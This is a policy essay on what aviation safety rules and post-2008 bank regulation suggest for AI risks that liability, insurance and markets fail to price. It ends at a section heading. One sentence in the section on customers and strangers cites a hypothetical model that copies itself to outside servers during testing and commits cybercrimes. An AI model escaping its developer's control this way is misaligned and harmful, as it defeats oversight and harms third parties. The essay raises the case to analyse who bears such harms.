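# Lessons from aviation safety and post-2008 financial regulation for governing AI risks that markets do not price

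## Why markets leave some risks unpriced

Commercial aviation and banking are among the most closely regulated industries in the world. Governments wrote much of aviation's rulebook after air crashes, and much of banking's after bank failures and financial crises. People who work on AI policy have for some years looked to older regulated industries for guidance. One example is the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mission critical* (2023), a briefing for the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England.

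Much of the worry is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Current models write software, answer questions in most fields and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. A handful of companies build them and many other firms build products on them, so a defect in one model can affect people who have never heard of it.

The argument for borrowing from aviation and banking has three steps:

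1. Some of the harm that AI could do would fall mostly on outsiders, so neither prices nor the threat of lawsuits will make developers take enough care.
2. Aviation and banking had comparable gaps, and rules narrowed them.
3. Governments should therefore write rules for AI before a disaster.

Thomas (2026) makes a recent version of this argument in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, using finance as the model. Thomas expects AI companies to discount the threat of lawsuits over a catastrophe because it would leave them unable to pay anyway. If the harm is irreversible, a court ruling afterwards comes too late to help.

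The conclusion needs more support than the two steps before it provide. Most aviation and banking rules came after disasters, so their record can show that rules narrow a gap, but it is less direct evidence that rules written early would do the same. Reasons to write rules early anyway include irreversible harm and the chance that a severe accident would turn users and lawmakers against the technology. The claim about outsiders comes first, and it is fairly standard economics.

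### Externalities, and what lawsuits can do about them

An externality is a cost that falls on people outside a transaction and so is missing from its price. An airliner that crashes into houses harms residents who never bought a ticket. When banks fail and stop lending, workers lose their jobs at firms that never dealt with those banks. In *Algorithmic Black Swans*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2024) gives the example of AI tools that write computer code, which sometimes contains security holes. These holes harm the programmer who uses the tool a little, but they do the most harm to the people who run the finished software, who have little recourse against the tool's developer.

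The economist Arthur Pigou thought uncompensated harm of this kind called for government action. Ronald Coase replied by asking how Pigou or any government could know enough to correct the problem, as Condon recounts in *The Chicago School's Coasean Incoherence*. Coase also pointed out that the two sides can sometimes reach a bargain themselves. A factory and its neighbor might manage that, but an AI developer can hardly bargain with the people its model will harm in three years, since nobody yet knows who they are.

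That leaves the courts. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) sets out the basic model, in which the victims are strangers to whoever harms them. Suppose a firm spends *x* on care, and the chance of an accident that does harm *h* is *p(x)*, which falls as *x* rises. The best *x* for society minimizes *x + p(x)h*, the cost of care plus the expected harm. At that point, the last dollar of care reduces expected harm by one dollar. If the law makes the firm pay *h* whenever it causes the accident (strict liability), the firm's own expected cost is also *x + p(x)h*, so it will choose the same *x*.

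A risk is unpriced when its expected cost is not reflected in what firms pay, charge, borrow at or insure for. An externality does not always leave a risk unpriced, because lawsuits sometimes make firms bear the cost of the harm they cause. Surnow's *Who Pays?* reports that after a data breach, the credit firm Equifax faced $575–700 million in legal settlements and at least $1 billion in court-ordered security work.

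Kolt gives several reasons why lawsuits may work less well for AI. Victims may be unable to trace their loss to the developer, especially if a programmer who failed to check the code is also at fault. Each victim's loss may be too small to sue over, even when the total is huge. The total may also exceed what any company or insurer could pay.

### A firm worth $50 billion and a $1 trillion accident

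Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof when it cannot pay for the harm it might cause, so liability deters it only up to the value of its assets. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000, who treats an accident that brings $100,000 of liability exactly like one that brings $30,000. If an accident is large enough, the same applies to a charter airline that leases its planes, a bank whose shareholders have put up $3 for every $100 it lends, and an AI start-up that owns little besides its code.

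Suppose a firm worth $50 billion has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. But the firm can't lose more than $50 billion, so its expected liability is at most $50 million a year. Its owners therefore have no financial reason to spend more than $50 million a year on a safety program, even one that would remove the danger entirely.

In practice they would stop well short of $50 million, because safety spending has diminishing returns. Suppose, purely for illustration, that every $10 million a year halves the chance of disaster. Minimizing *x + p(x)h*, once with the firm's maximum loss in place of *h* and once with the full harm, gives roughly this:

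| | What suits the firm | What suits society |
|---|---|---|
| Loss that counts if disaster strikes | $50 billion | $1 trillion |
| Safety spending per year | $18 million | $61 million |
| Remaining chance of disaster per year | 1 in 3,500 | 1 in 69,000 |
| Remaining expected harm per year | $289 million | $14 million |

Spending the missing $43 million would have removed about $274 million of expected harm. The firm leaves the chance of disaster 20 times higher than it should be, which is the ratio of $1 trillion to $50 billion.

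Baker (2026), in *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design*, does a similar calculation for a case from the writer Dean Ball, in which a company worth $800 billion has a model that helps someone carry out a $5 trillion cyberattack. Baker assumes that $400 billion of claims would be enough to bankrupt the company, since much of its market value is goodwill. If the attack has a 1-in-10,000 chance of happening, avoiding it is worth $500 million to society and $40 million to the company. Assuming diminishing returns to safety spending, the company spends $13.3 million when $35.2 million would be justified. Baker argues that companies in this position have quite a lot of incentive to avoid catastrophe, but much less than everyone else needs them to have. This seems right as a correction to Ball, who wrote that they have "little incentive" to do so.

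How bad the problem is depends partly on the legal rule. Under a negligence rule, a firm that takes what the court considers due care owes no damages, and Shavell showed that this makes judgment-proofness a milder problem than it is under strict liability. The firm in the example would still be careless, because due care costs $61 million a year and carelessness costs it about $32 million ($18 million of spending plus $14 million of expected liability). On the same assumptions, though, a firm worth more than about $370 billion would take full care, even if it could pay for little more than a third of the damage. But the court has to know what due care would have been, which is difficult with a technology this new.

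Whether a risk goes unpriced also depends on how rich the firm is. Trout (2025) asked in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* which AI developers could survive a $20 billion liability, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and so has a professional interest in the answer.) Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could pay. Smaller start-ups probably could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic might have to persuade their investors to put in more money.

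Such judgments go out of date quickly. Trout used a valuation of about $60 billion for Anthropic, from early 2025, but by May 2026 Ball was using $800 billion. A firm worth that much would count up to $800 million of the $1 billion in the example, which closes most of the gap, though a $5 trillion accident would widen it again.

Owners also stand to lose their future profits if the firm fails. Trout describes a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which this prospect can make them careful, even excessively so, if liability is the main threat to the firm's survival. In the same model, if the main threat is ordinary commercial failure, as it may be for a start-up that is losing money, owners take even less care than judgment-proofness alone would predict.

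Trout thinks other pressures matter more than judgment-proofness for the largest developers, including the race for market share and the high upfront cost of safety research, which also benefits rivals who paid nothing for it. Thomas argues that a company that invests more in safety releases its models later and loses customers. The Australian minister Andrew Leigh lists competition and externalities that fall on future generations among the reasons institutions underinvest in preventing human extinction (Australian Treasury, 2026). Bankruptcy is therefore only one cause of the gap, though its effect is the easiest to calculate.

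### Moral hazard, tail risk and systemic risk

When a firm is judgment-proof, its victims bear part of the loss. Moral hazard arises when a firm takes less care because someone else, typically an insurer or the taxpayer, will pay for part of the loss. A fully insured airline might cut pilot training if its insurer cannot easily check. A bank that expects a government rescue can make riskier loans, and its own lenders have less reason to object. An AI developer might also expect a rescue if enough of the economy ran on its models. Trout argues that governments cannot credibly promise to let a critical industry fail, and cites the 2008 financial crisis as an example.

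Insurance can strengthen or weaken a firm's incentive to take care. Shavell argues that an insurer who can observe a firm's precautions will charge less for good ones, which restores the incentive, but that a firm whose insurer can't observe them has less reason to take care than it had uninsured.

A tail risk is the risk of a rare loss far larger than the usual ones. Examples include two full airliners colliding over a city, a nationwide fall in house prices that makes mortgages fail everywhere at once, and an attacker using an AI model to shut down a power grid. In a spring 2026 survey in the Federal Reserve's *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System* (2026), respondents did not list a successful cyberattack among their top risks, but they said it could have the most severe consequences.

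Losses like these are hard to price even for a firm that would have to pay for them in full. Trout reviews evidence that people tend either to treat very small probabilities as zero or to exaggerate them greatly, and that managers, who hold their posts for only a few years, are hard to hold accountable for very rare accidents. Someone who ran the $50 billion firm for ten years with no safety program would have a 99 percent chance of never seeing the disaster. Even the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, reports evidence in *Apocalypse Next* that markets misprice risk.

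Systemic risk is the risk that one failure will spread, or many firms will fail together, and damage the whole system. A fault in a shared air traffic control system can ground every airline at once. When a troubled bank sells its bonds in a hurry, the price drops and other banks that hold the same bonds lose money. With AI, the worry is that many firms depend on the same few models. The advocacy group Better Markets (2026) warns that this could make financial firms act alike and so amplify shocks. Dawn's *IMF warns of ‘inevitable’ AI cyber threats* (2026) reports a related warning from the International Monetary Fund that reliance on a small number of platforms and cloud providers increases the damage from any single weakness that attackers exploit. No single user of a popular model has much reason to consider the risk its use adds for everyone else.

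### Customers and strangers

Whether a market corrects a danger depends a good deal on who gets hurt. Trout separates product accidents, which injure a firm's customers, from accidents that injure third parties. An injury from a power tool without a guard is a product accident, and so is a plane crash caused by a manufacturing defect. A nuclear meltdown mostly harms third parties, who had no say in the risk.

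AI can produce both kinds. In one of Trout's examples, a company uses another firm's coding agent, which introduces a bug into an important platform and causes widespread shutdowns. In another, a model copies itself to outside servers while its developer is still testing it, and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone stops it.

Customers can punish a firm for a product accident by buying from someone else or paying less, and a firm that expects this has a reason to be careful even where the law is weak. But customers have to be able to see the danger, and Kolt doubts that software engineers can always judge the security of the code an AI tool gives them. People who aren't customers can also be harmed, and they have no purchase to withhold. Investors don't supply this pressure either, because they price the loss to the firm. A study described in Marginal Revolution's *The Anatomy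 of Cyber Risk* (2026) found that options markets price companies' own exposure to cyberattack, which is different from the harm an AI developer might do to other people.

Harm to customers can't always be separated from harm to strangers. A plane crash can kill both passengers and people on the ground, and Kolt's coding tool harms the programmer who pays for it as well as the public. Still, the argument for AI rules is strongest for harm to strangers, and weaker for a chatbot that gives its subscribers bad advice.

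### Why these two industries

Aviation and banking are a useful pair because their disasters are so different. An air accident is visible and local. It happens at a known time, usually to one aircraft, and there have been enough accidents for people to compare them and learn. Many of the victims are passengers, and airlines want to keep passengers' business. A banking crisis is rare and involves many firms. It builds up unseen, often over years in which the loans that will cause it look profitable, and people who never dealt with the banks that made those loans bear much of the cost.

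The frequency of disasters affects firms' incentives as well as how much can be learned. Trout argues that frequent disasters leave firms less room to put off safety research and make it harder for overconfident firms to last. Large AI accidents have not been frequent, so Trout treats them, for practical purposes, as rare events of very uncertain probability. This makes them more like banking crises. Faulty code and bad advice from AI systems, however, occur often enough to study case by case, much as investigators study air accidents.

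## How far customers, investors and insurers price safety

Market pressure for safety should work most easily on airlines. Most people who die in a crash are customers, crashes are widely reported, and travelers can usually book with a different airline next time. If customers and investors hardly punish carelessness by airlines, they are unlikely to punish it in industries where the victims have no dealings with the company.

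### What a crash costs an airline

Economists measure how much customers punish an airline for a crash by comparing the number of passengers it carried afterwards with an estimate of the number it would have carried without the crash. To measure investors' reaction, they use an event study. They take the change in the airline's share price just after the crash, subtract the change expected from the movement of the whole market, and treat the remainder as investors' estimate of what the crash will cost the company.

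Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, studied how American crashes affected airlines' passenger numbers and share prices. They found little or no loss of passengers before Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, and weak evidence of a loss afterwards. The fall in share value was statistically significant but "quite small relative to the total social cost of the accident". Moses and Savage, in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, report that the average fall in that study was $4.5 million. Even at a low value of $1 million per life, a crash that kills 100 people does $100 million of harm, more than 20 times the average fall in share value.

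This comparison slightly understates how far the market prices safety. Airlines insure against most of the direct costs of a crash, so their shareholders have already paid part of those costs through premiums. But premiums encourage care only if they depend on the airline's own precautions. Lost demand is also hard to measure because, as Savage points out in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, an airline may cut its fares after a crash. Savage puts the loss that Borenstein and Zimmerman found at 10–15 percent of one month's traffic. A study of Taiwan between 1981 and 1999 found a larger loss, about 22 percent of monthly traffic for two and a half months, and rival airlines temporarily lost 5 percent too.

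Fault does seem to matter to investors. In a 1989 event study, Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney found that share prices fell when the airline was to blame for a crash and barely reacted when it was not. This is what we would expect if investors price safety, though the losses were again modest. Chalk (1987), in *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety*, studied manufacturers and found that a fatal crash that raised doubts about an aircraft's structure cost its maker $21.3 million on average. Chalk concluded that regulation and lawsuits could not account for all of this loss.

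Later studies cover many more accidents. *The Financial Market Effects of International Aviation Disasters*, by Akyildirim, Corbet and colleagues, cites a study of 138 disasters involving listed US carriers between 1962 and 2003. Within one trading day, the airline's shares fell by 2.8 percent on average, and the manufacturer's by 0.8 percent. The paper's own sample covers 610 incidents from 1995 to 2019. Share prices became much more volatile in the ten days after an incident, especially if many people had died, but were back to normal within sixty days.

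Investors can also overreact. Akyildirim and colleagues describe research by Guy Kaplanski and Haim Levy, who found that the stock market as a whole loses more than $60 billion after an air disaster that does at most $1 billion of damage, and that prices start to recover within two days. Such a market-wide fall does not reward the safer airlines. Share prices can also fall when no one dies. Kunkel and Beyer found that company value across the industry fell by nearly 5 percent after a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines flight in January 2024.

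Savage observes that the mainstream American airlines have statistically indistinguishable safety records, although economic theory predicts that airlines would split into safe, expensive ones and cheap, risky ones to avoid competing on price alone. Passengers don't push harder for safety because crashes are too rare for them to rank airlines by, and even professionals struggle to say how much a given amount of training or maintenance improves safety. Airlines consider it unseemly to advertise a better crash record, and doing so might scare people off flying altogether. An airline therefore can't charge more for being safer than the rest, while one that skimps on safety saves money at once and can charge the usual fare for years before it crashes.

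Passengers do recognize and avoid a few notorious airlines. They also dread air crashes out of proportion to the risk, and more than they dread handguns or motorcycles. Savage thinks this dread helps explain why flying is so safe overall.

All of this evidence comes from an industry that governments already regulated. Passengers may keep flying with an airline after a crash because they trust the regulator to ground any airline that is really dangerous. If so, they might be much choosier without a regulator. The event studies therefore show that market penalties are small when regulation is in place, but not how large they would be without it.

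### Bank prices before and after 2008

Unlike airlines, banks have a market that prices their risk of failure. Traders in this market buy and sell credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults. The buyer pays a yearly fee, quoted as a percentage of the sum covered, and a higher fee means traders consider default more likely or more costly.

*The Turner Review*, which Britain's Financial Services Authority published in 2009, averaged these fees for a group of large financial firms that included Citigroup, Lehman Brothers and Royal Bank of Scotland. Just before the crash of 2007, the average implied that risk was at a historic low. It peaked at 6.54 percent in September 2008. Traders had been moderately good at ranking the banks by risk. They charged more for Northern Rock, the British lender that soon suffered a run, but they missed the danger that all the banks shared.

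Shareholders were no better at restraining risk-taking. Rising share prices encouraged managers who were expanding aggressively, and investors pressed banks to return capital that would later have absorbed losses. One reason was that banks often estimated risk from the previous twelve months of prices, so a calm year made the next one look safe. The review concluded that market discipline could not play a major role in restraining banks.

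Even with a perfect forecast, the fee on a credit default swap would have left out part of the cost of a bank's failure, because it covers only the loss to the bank's lenders.

The fees were also low because lenders expected governments to rescue the largest banks, known as "too big to fail." These banks can borrow at lower rates than their risks justify, and the saving is a subsidy that no legislature approved. A bank with $500 billion of debt saves $1 billion a year if the expected rescue lowers its interest rate by a fifth of a percentage point.

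Estimates of the subsidy vary widely. The IMF's *Big Banks Benefit From Government Subsidies* (2014) puts it at up to $70 billion for American banks and up to $300 billion for euro area banks in 2012. Isch-Taudien, Monnet and Niepelt, in *Pricing liquidity support*, estimate that the subsidy saved the Swiss bank UBS at least $2.9 billion in 2022.

The largest banks' borrowing advantage has probably shrunk in the United States. Huddleston (2014) reported that government auditors found it had narrowed since the crisis. Berndt, Duffie and Zhu (2025), in *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*, estimated the chance of a rescue implied by the prices of six large American banks' debt, shares and options. According to the American Economic Association's *Still too big to fail?* (2025), a summary of their work, investors before 2008 saw about a 5 percent chance that the government would let such a bank's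 creditors take the loss, and since then they have seen an average chance of about 13 percent.

Lenders lose money only when an insolvent bank is not rescued, so if the chance of no rescue rises from 5 to 13 percent, they should charge about 2.6 times as much for the same risk of insolvency. Berndt and colleagues found that, for a given insolvency risk, the banks' borrowing costs rose by about 170 percent, to 2.7 times their earlier level. So investors respond to policy when it threatens their own money. They still expect a rescue nearly nine times out of ten, and *Systemic at Home* (Deen and Dimitrov, 2026) describes a similar premium as persistent in Europe.

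Size alone does not seem to produce this subsidy. *End of Market Discipline* (Acharya, Anginer and Warburton, 2016) compared the borrowing costs of large and small firms in finance and in other industries. Large firms had an advantage in both, but it was substantially greater in finance. An AI developer would therefore probably not get such a subsidy just by being large.

### What insurers will cover, and what investors hear

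Many businesses have insurance against AI losses without having asked for it, because their cyber and general liability policies don't exclude many of the harms AI can cause. Insurers call this silent cover, and some are now ending it. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, offered them optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026.

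The think tank CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* treats this retreat as more than temporary. It cites the Geneva Association, an insurance research body, which assessed generative AI against the industry's nine standard tests of whether a risk is insurable. Generative AI failed three and was under strain on five more. The worst problem is that insurers can't see which models a customer runs, what the customer uses them for, or whether the safeguards the customer describes exist.

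*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) lists start-ups that are entering the market to help insurers price AI risk or to provide dedicated cover. They include Armilla AI, Testudo, Vouch and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works. Their main customers are businesses that want to use AI tools but don't know how far to trust the young companies selling them.

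The developers themselves are harder to insure. Trout reports that OpenAI and Anthropic already can't buy enough cover, because insurers are reluctant to cover multibillion-dollar lawsuits. According to Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026), some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money for claims, and Anthropic is reportedly using some of its own funds toward a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The catastrophes that worry people most would cause far larger damages.

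Law professors Abraham and Sharkey (2026) think the alarm about insuring AI is overdone. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, they expect dedicated AI cover to grow as cyber insurance did, from almost nothing to a business worth $16.6 billion in the United States. They may well be right about the growth, but a large AI insurance market would not necessarily make anyone safer.

Investors hear mostly about AI risks that threaten their investment. Microsoft's annual reports, for example, warn that flaws in its AI could lead to lawsuits, regulation and damage to its reputation. American securities law requires listed companies to describe the risks of investing in them, so they have to disclose a possible catastrophe only to the extent that it would hurt shareholders. Privately held developers don't have to publish such reports.

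A few economists have looked for catastrophic AI risk in asset prices. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish reasoned that people who expect either extinction or enormous wealth within a few decades have less reason to save, so if many investors held such beliefs, long-term interest rates after inflation should be high. They argued that rates in 2023 were too low for many investors to be expecting either outcome soon.

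Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi later examined US bond yields around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields tended to fall, perhaps because investors had come to think extreme outcomes less likely or expected slower growth. Neither study could test whether investors charge careless developers more than careful ones, which is the price difference that would affect developers' behavior.

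### Schwarcz and Wolff against Trout

Insurers are the most promising candidates to price safety, because they can inspect a customer before taking on its risks. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) makes the main argument against relying on them, using cyber insurance as its test case.

In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to work out how to expand cyber insurance. The hope was that insurers would learn from claims which defenses worked and give discounts to customers who adopted them, as fire insurers do for sprinklers. Insurers could also update their terms every year, much faster than a government can rewrite a regulation. The market grew, but insurers mostly did not offer discounts for good security.

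Schwarcz and Wolff explain why most cyber insurers set premiums by revenue and industry rather than by how good a customer's security was. Companies hid most incidents and attackers changed their methods, so past claims were a poor guide to future losses. A surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 took insurers by surprise. Inspecting a large company's network properly is expensive, so insurers sent questionnaires, which could show whether a company encrypted its data but not how well. Pricing by revenue and industry was enough to keep insurers solvent, but it meant customers could not lower their premiums by improving their security.

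Cyber insurers also feared that one flaw in Windows or in Amazon's cloud service would hit thousands of customers at once, so they excluded some catastrophes and limited how much cover they sold. Schwarcz and Wolff expect all of this to happen again with AI, where data on past harm is scarcer, safety is harder to assess, and most companies rely on a few models. The two want governments to require incident reports, audits and tests instead of waiting. It took Congress until 2022, ten years after the Homeland Security meeting, to pass a law requiring reports of major cyber incidents.

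Trout accepts much of this history but draws a different conclusion. (Trout did the research before joining the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did not fund it.) In the framework in Trout's longer article, insurance creates moral hazard but also gives the insurer a reason to prevent losses, by inspecting customers, setting conditions or funding research. Insurance reduces harm overall only if this prevention outweighs the moral hazard.

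According to Trout, the second effect can be largest where customers were taking too little care to begin with. Those cases are probably catastrophes that harm strangers, since buyers already put some pressure on companies over defective products. An insurer can also pay for safety measures that no single customer would. For instance, a fireproof house protects the houses next door, so a company that insures the whole street benefits from that protection too.

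Trout also thinks Schwarcz and Wolff's verdict on cyber insurance is out of date. Some insurers now scan their customers' systems continuously instead of relying on a yearly form, and they have agreed to require certain defenses, such as a second login step. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* likewise credits worried cyber insurers with making that step standard. Neither source gives a figure for how many attacks these changes prevented, so it is hard to say how far the verdict needs revising.

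Trout argues that even crude premiums would do some good because they rise with the scale of a company's activity, so a developer that deployed its models more widely would pay more. Because this would slow careful and careless developers alike, it is a weaker benefit than the one people hoped for from cyber insurance.

For catastrophes, Trout relies on the record of nuclear insurers. In the 1970s, with very little data, they estimated one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, while a government report at the time put the rate at one per 20,000. For 100 reactors, the insurers' estimate meant one incident every four years and the government's meant one every 200 years. The insurers turned out to be much closer to the actual rate. Trout also gives them some credit for a more than tenfold fall in critical safety incidents since then, but federal regulators were inspecting the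 same plants, so the insurers' share is uncertain.

Trout thinks none of this would happen with AI by default. Insurers would exclude catastrophes, and the richest developers would insure themselves through captives, which are subsidiaries that insure their parent company. Trout therefore proposes that developers set up a mutual, a nonprofit insurer owned by its customers. Each member would have a stake in the others' safety, and no member would control the board. If developers refused, the government could require them to carry insurance for catastrophic harm only, forbid captives, and make insurers offer the cover through a joint pool.

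The firm in the earlier example is worth $50 billion and has a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of doing $1 trillion of harm. A compulsory $20 billion policy, priced exactly to the risk, would cost it $20 million a year. That premium alone would raise its owners' expected yearly loss only from $50 million to $70 million, against expected harm of $1 billion. If the premium were flat, the same policy would leave the firm with no direct financial reason to take care to avoid a $20 billion accident.

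Trout's case therefore depends on inspection, and on whether an insurer with $20 billion to lose would demand safeguards that the developer would not otherwise adopt. It might, if it could hire people who understood the models as well as the developers do, and if it was willing to refuse cover to one of the few companies that own it.

The two sides have similar views on disclosure. Both describe how cyber insurers or their lawyers have kept findings about a breach off the record in case those findings helped someone sue, and both want companies to reveal more. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) discusses a 2025 California law that requires large developers to report their risks and safeguards but limits financial penalties to $1 million.

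Trout would go further and make developers pay for certain catastrophes even when they are not at fault, so that insurers would put more effort into preventing harm and less into disputing blame. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) also recommends strict liability for some AI harms.

### Where governments shared the risk

Private insurers have before now refused to carry a large risk alone. In the 1950s they would offer only $60 million of liability cover for a nuclear plant, and power companies were unwilling to build reactors while a larger claim could ruin them. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which required operators to buy the $60 million of cover, promised up to $500 million more from the government, and capped total liability at $560 million.

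In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's share with money from the industry. Today the operator of a large plant buys $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of every large reactor in the country must contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Each operator therefore has a financial interest in how well its competitors run their plants, a feature that Trout's mutual would copy.

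The liability cap is harder to defend as a way to price risk. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the cost of the Fukushima disaster at 21.5 trillion yen, nearly $200 billion. An American accident on that scale would cost about twelve times what the pool could pay, and victims would have to rely on Congress for the rest. Even without a cap, an operator can't pay more than it has, so the law in effect replaces that limit with a statutory one. In exchange, victims can count on $16 billion, which few operators could pay alone.

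The attacks of September 11, 2001 suddenly created a similar problem. Insurers lost $32.5 billion, according to Trout, and then cut back terrorism cover or stopped selling it. Major construction projects stalled because banks often required this cover before lending. Insurers also gave airlines a week's notice that they would cancel cover for damage to third parties from war or terrorism. The US government began insuring the airlines itself and did so until 2014, when they returned to private insurers.

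For other businesses, Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002, which requires insurers to offer terrorism cover. After a large attack, each insurer pays a deductible and the government pays most of the remaining losses, up to a combined limit of $100 billion a year. The government charges no premium in advance but can recover money afterwards through a surcharge on policyholders. Congress intended the program to last three years but has kept renewing it.

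A free government backstop makes more sense for terrorism than it would for AI. The owner of an office tower has little influence over whether terrorists attack it, so cheap cover does not make an attack much more likely. But an AI developer's own decisions largely determine how dangerous its models are. If the government covered the worst outcomes for free, it would give developers the same kind of subsidy that large banks had before 2008.

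### Putting markets to work on purpose

Philip Moreira Tomei, Rupal Jain and Matija Franklin know these weaknesses but still want markets to have a large role in governing AI. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) names four channels: insurance, audits, the conditions that large buyers attach to purchases, and the checks that investors make before investing. It argues that standard disclosures about AI risk would let investors and buyers act on dangers they can't otherwise see, but it doesn't claim that these channels would protect the public without regulation. The event studies of crashes give the argument for disclosure some support, since share prices responded once it was clear who was to blame.

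Better information would not make anyone pay for harm to strangers, however. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, go further by proposing that governments set a safety target and license private companies to act as regulators. Developers would have to hire one of these companies, which would compete to meet the target most cheaply. Hadfield and Clark hope this would bring in technical skill that public agencies struggle to hire. Trout considers such schemes an attempt to "reinvent the wheel", since insurance is a mature industry that governments already know how to regulate.

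Developers might choose whichever regulator was most lenient. Banks did something like this before 2008, when they paid credit-rating agencies to grade their mortgage securities and could go to another agency if they disliked the grade. Under Hadfield and Clark's scheme, the government could revoke the license of a private regulator that missed its target. But officials would first have to know that the target had been missed, and with rare catastrophes they might find out only after one had happened.

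## How early air crashes led to federal rules, 1918 to 1958

For more than twenty years after the Wright brothers first flew in 1903, the United States had no federal safety rules for civilian pilots or aircraft. Anyone with a plane could fly it and sell rides.

The Post Office was the first civilian organization to fly on a large scale. It started carrying mail by air in 1918, mostly in surplus military planes, and expected pilots to keep to the timetable in bad weather. In the de Havilland DH-4, the pilot sat between the engine and the mail compartment, so even a minor crash could be fatal. More than 30 airmail pilots died before private contractors took over the last routes in 1927.

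Pilots won one of the earliest safety rules. *Divided by Design* (Woolard, 2026) describes how the Post Office fired two of them in 1919 for refusing to fly in heavy fog, and the others went on strike. After three days, managers agreed that staff at each airfield would decide whether the weather was fit for flying. Passengers and people on the ground could not bargain in this way.

The greatest danger came from barnstormers, freelance pilots who toured country fairs performing stunts. They had 179 accidents in 1923, in which 85 people died, according to *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* in Issues in Science and Technology. These counts are hard to turn into an accident rate because owners did not have to register their planes or report how far they flew.

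Before there were federal rules, insurers tried to make flying safer, as some people now hope they will do for AI. From 1921, an association of aircraft insurers required every plane its members covered to be registered with Underwriters Laboratories, a product safety testing company that inspected the planes and assessed the pilots. However, barnstormers who flew without insurance could ignore these requirements.

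### Why manufacturers asked for rules

Aircraft manufacturers wanted to sell planes to airlines, and airlines needed passengers who were not afraid to fly. A barnstormer who crashed in front of a crowd frightened away other companies' customers and did not have to compensate those companies. Federal licensing would restrain the most reckless pilots and let the rest of the industry advertise that the government had checked its planes.

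A 1925 law also gave investors a financial reason to want federal involvement. It let private airlines bid for airmail contracts, which attracted large investors who wanted lighted routes and weather forecasts that no single airline would pay for. Downs, in *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926*, quotes Secretary of Commerce Herbert Hoover describing aviation as "the only industry that favors it be regulated by the government", but adds that this was not quite accurate.

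Barnstormers did not favor federal regulation. They flew cheap, worn planes, and danger was part of what they sold, so many of them expected licensing to put them out of business. Some members of Congress thought regulation was a matter for the states, and others worried about landowners' rights to the air above their property. Several aviation bills had failed by 1925.

A military crash helped to break the deadlock. In September 1925 the Navy airship *Shenandoah* broke up in a storm, and General Billy Mitchell, who wanted an independent air force, publicly accused the government of criminal neglect. Mitchell's allies in Congress wanted to put all aviation, civil and military, under one department. President Coolidge did not want this, and he asked a banker friend, Dwight Morrow, to lead an inquiry. Morrow's board heard 99 witnesses and reported in little more than a month. It recommended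 keeping civil aviation separate and setting up an office for it in the Department of Commerce, and Congress passed a law along these lines in May 1926.

The industry therefore asked for rules while it was still small and before an airline disaster made them unavoidable. Its motive was strong because one company's accident could drive customers away from the others. AI companies have a similar motive when a rival's failure would make their own customers nervous. The motive is weaker when the victims would not be customers, unless the companies expect lawmakers to react.

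### What the Air Commerce Act required

The *Air Commerce Act of 1926* told the Secretary of Commerce to write and enforce safety rules. The Act and the first regulations under it, which took effect at the end of that year, did the following:

- **Pilots and mechanics** needed a federal license to work in interstate or foreign air commerce, and pilots had to pass a medical examination.
- **Aircraft** in that commerce needed a license too. The Secretary could demand the design, the engineering calculations behind it and details of the materials.
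- **Everyone using the airways** had to obey federal traffic rules, including rules on safe altitudes and on avoiding collisions.
- **The government** would light and chart the main routes, provide weather reports for pilots, and investigate accidents.

The penalty for most violations was $500, but the Secretary could also suspend or revoke a license, which was a more serious threat to an airline. The Act let the Secretary accept reports from manufacturers' own qualified employees, so manufacturers did not face inspectors at every step. This was an early form of delegated certification, in which a manufacturer's staff make some of the regulator's safety findings.

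The Department of Commerce's new Aeronautics Branch drafted the regulations after meeting pilots, manufacturers and airlines. It gave owners until the following spring to apply for licenses. It issued the first type certificate, its approval of an aircraft design, for a three-seat biplane in March 1927. By January 1930 it had approved 287 designs, according to a chronology by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation today.

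Flying was still dangerous after the 1926 Act. MIT's aeronautics department presents the Act as a response to the decade's many fatal accidents, but its figures are for 1929, three years later. That was the worst year on record, with 51 fatal accidents. At the same rate, today's airlines would have about 20 fatal accidents a day.

Part of the reason is that many rules that mattered to airline passengers came later. From 1930, an airline needed a certificate showing that it had enough qualified staff and well-maintained planes. The Branch began requiring copilots on some flights in 1931. From 1933, pilots on interstate passenger services had to show that they could fly by instruments alone. The Branch could add these rules without a new act of Congress each time.

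### The Rockne crash and the secret accident reports

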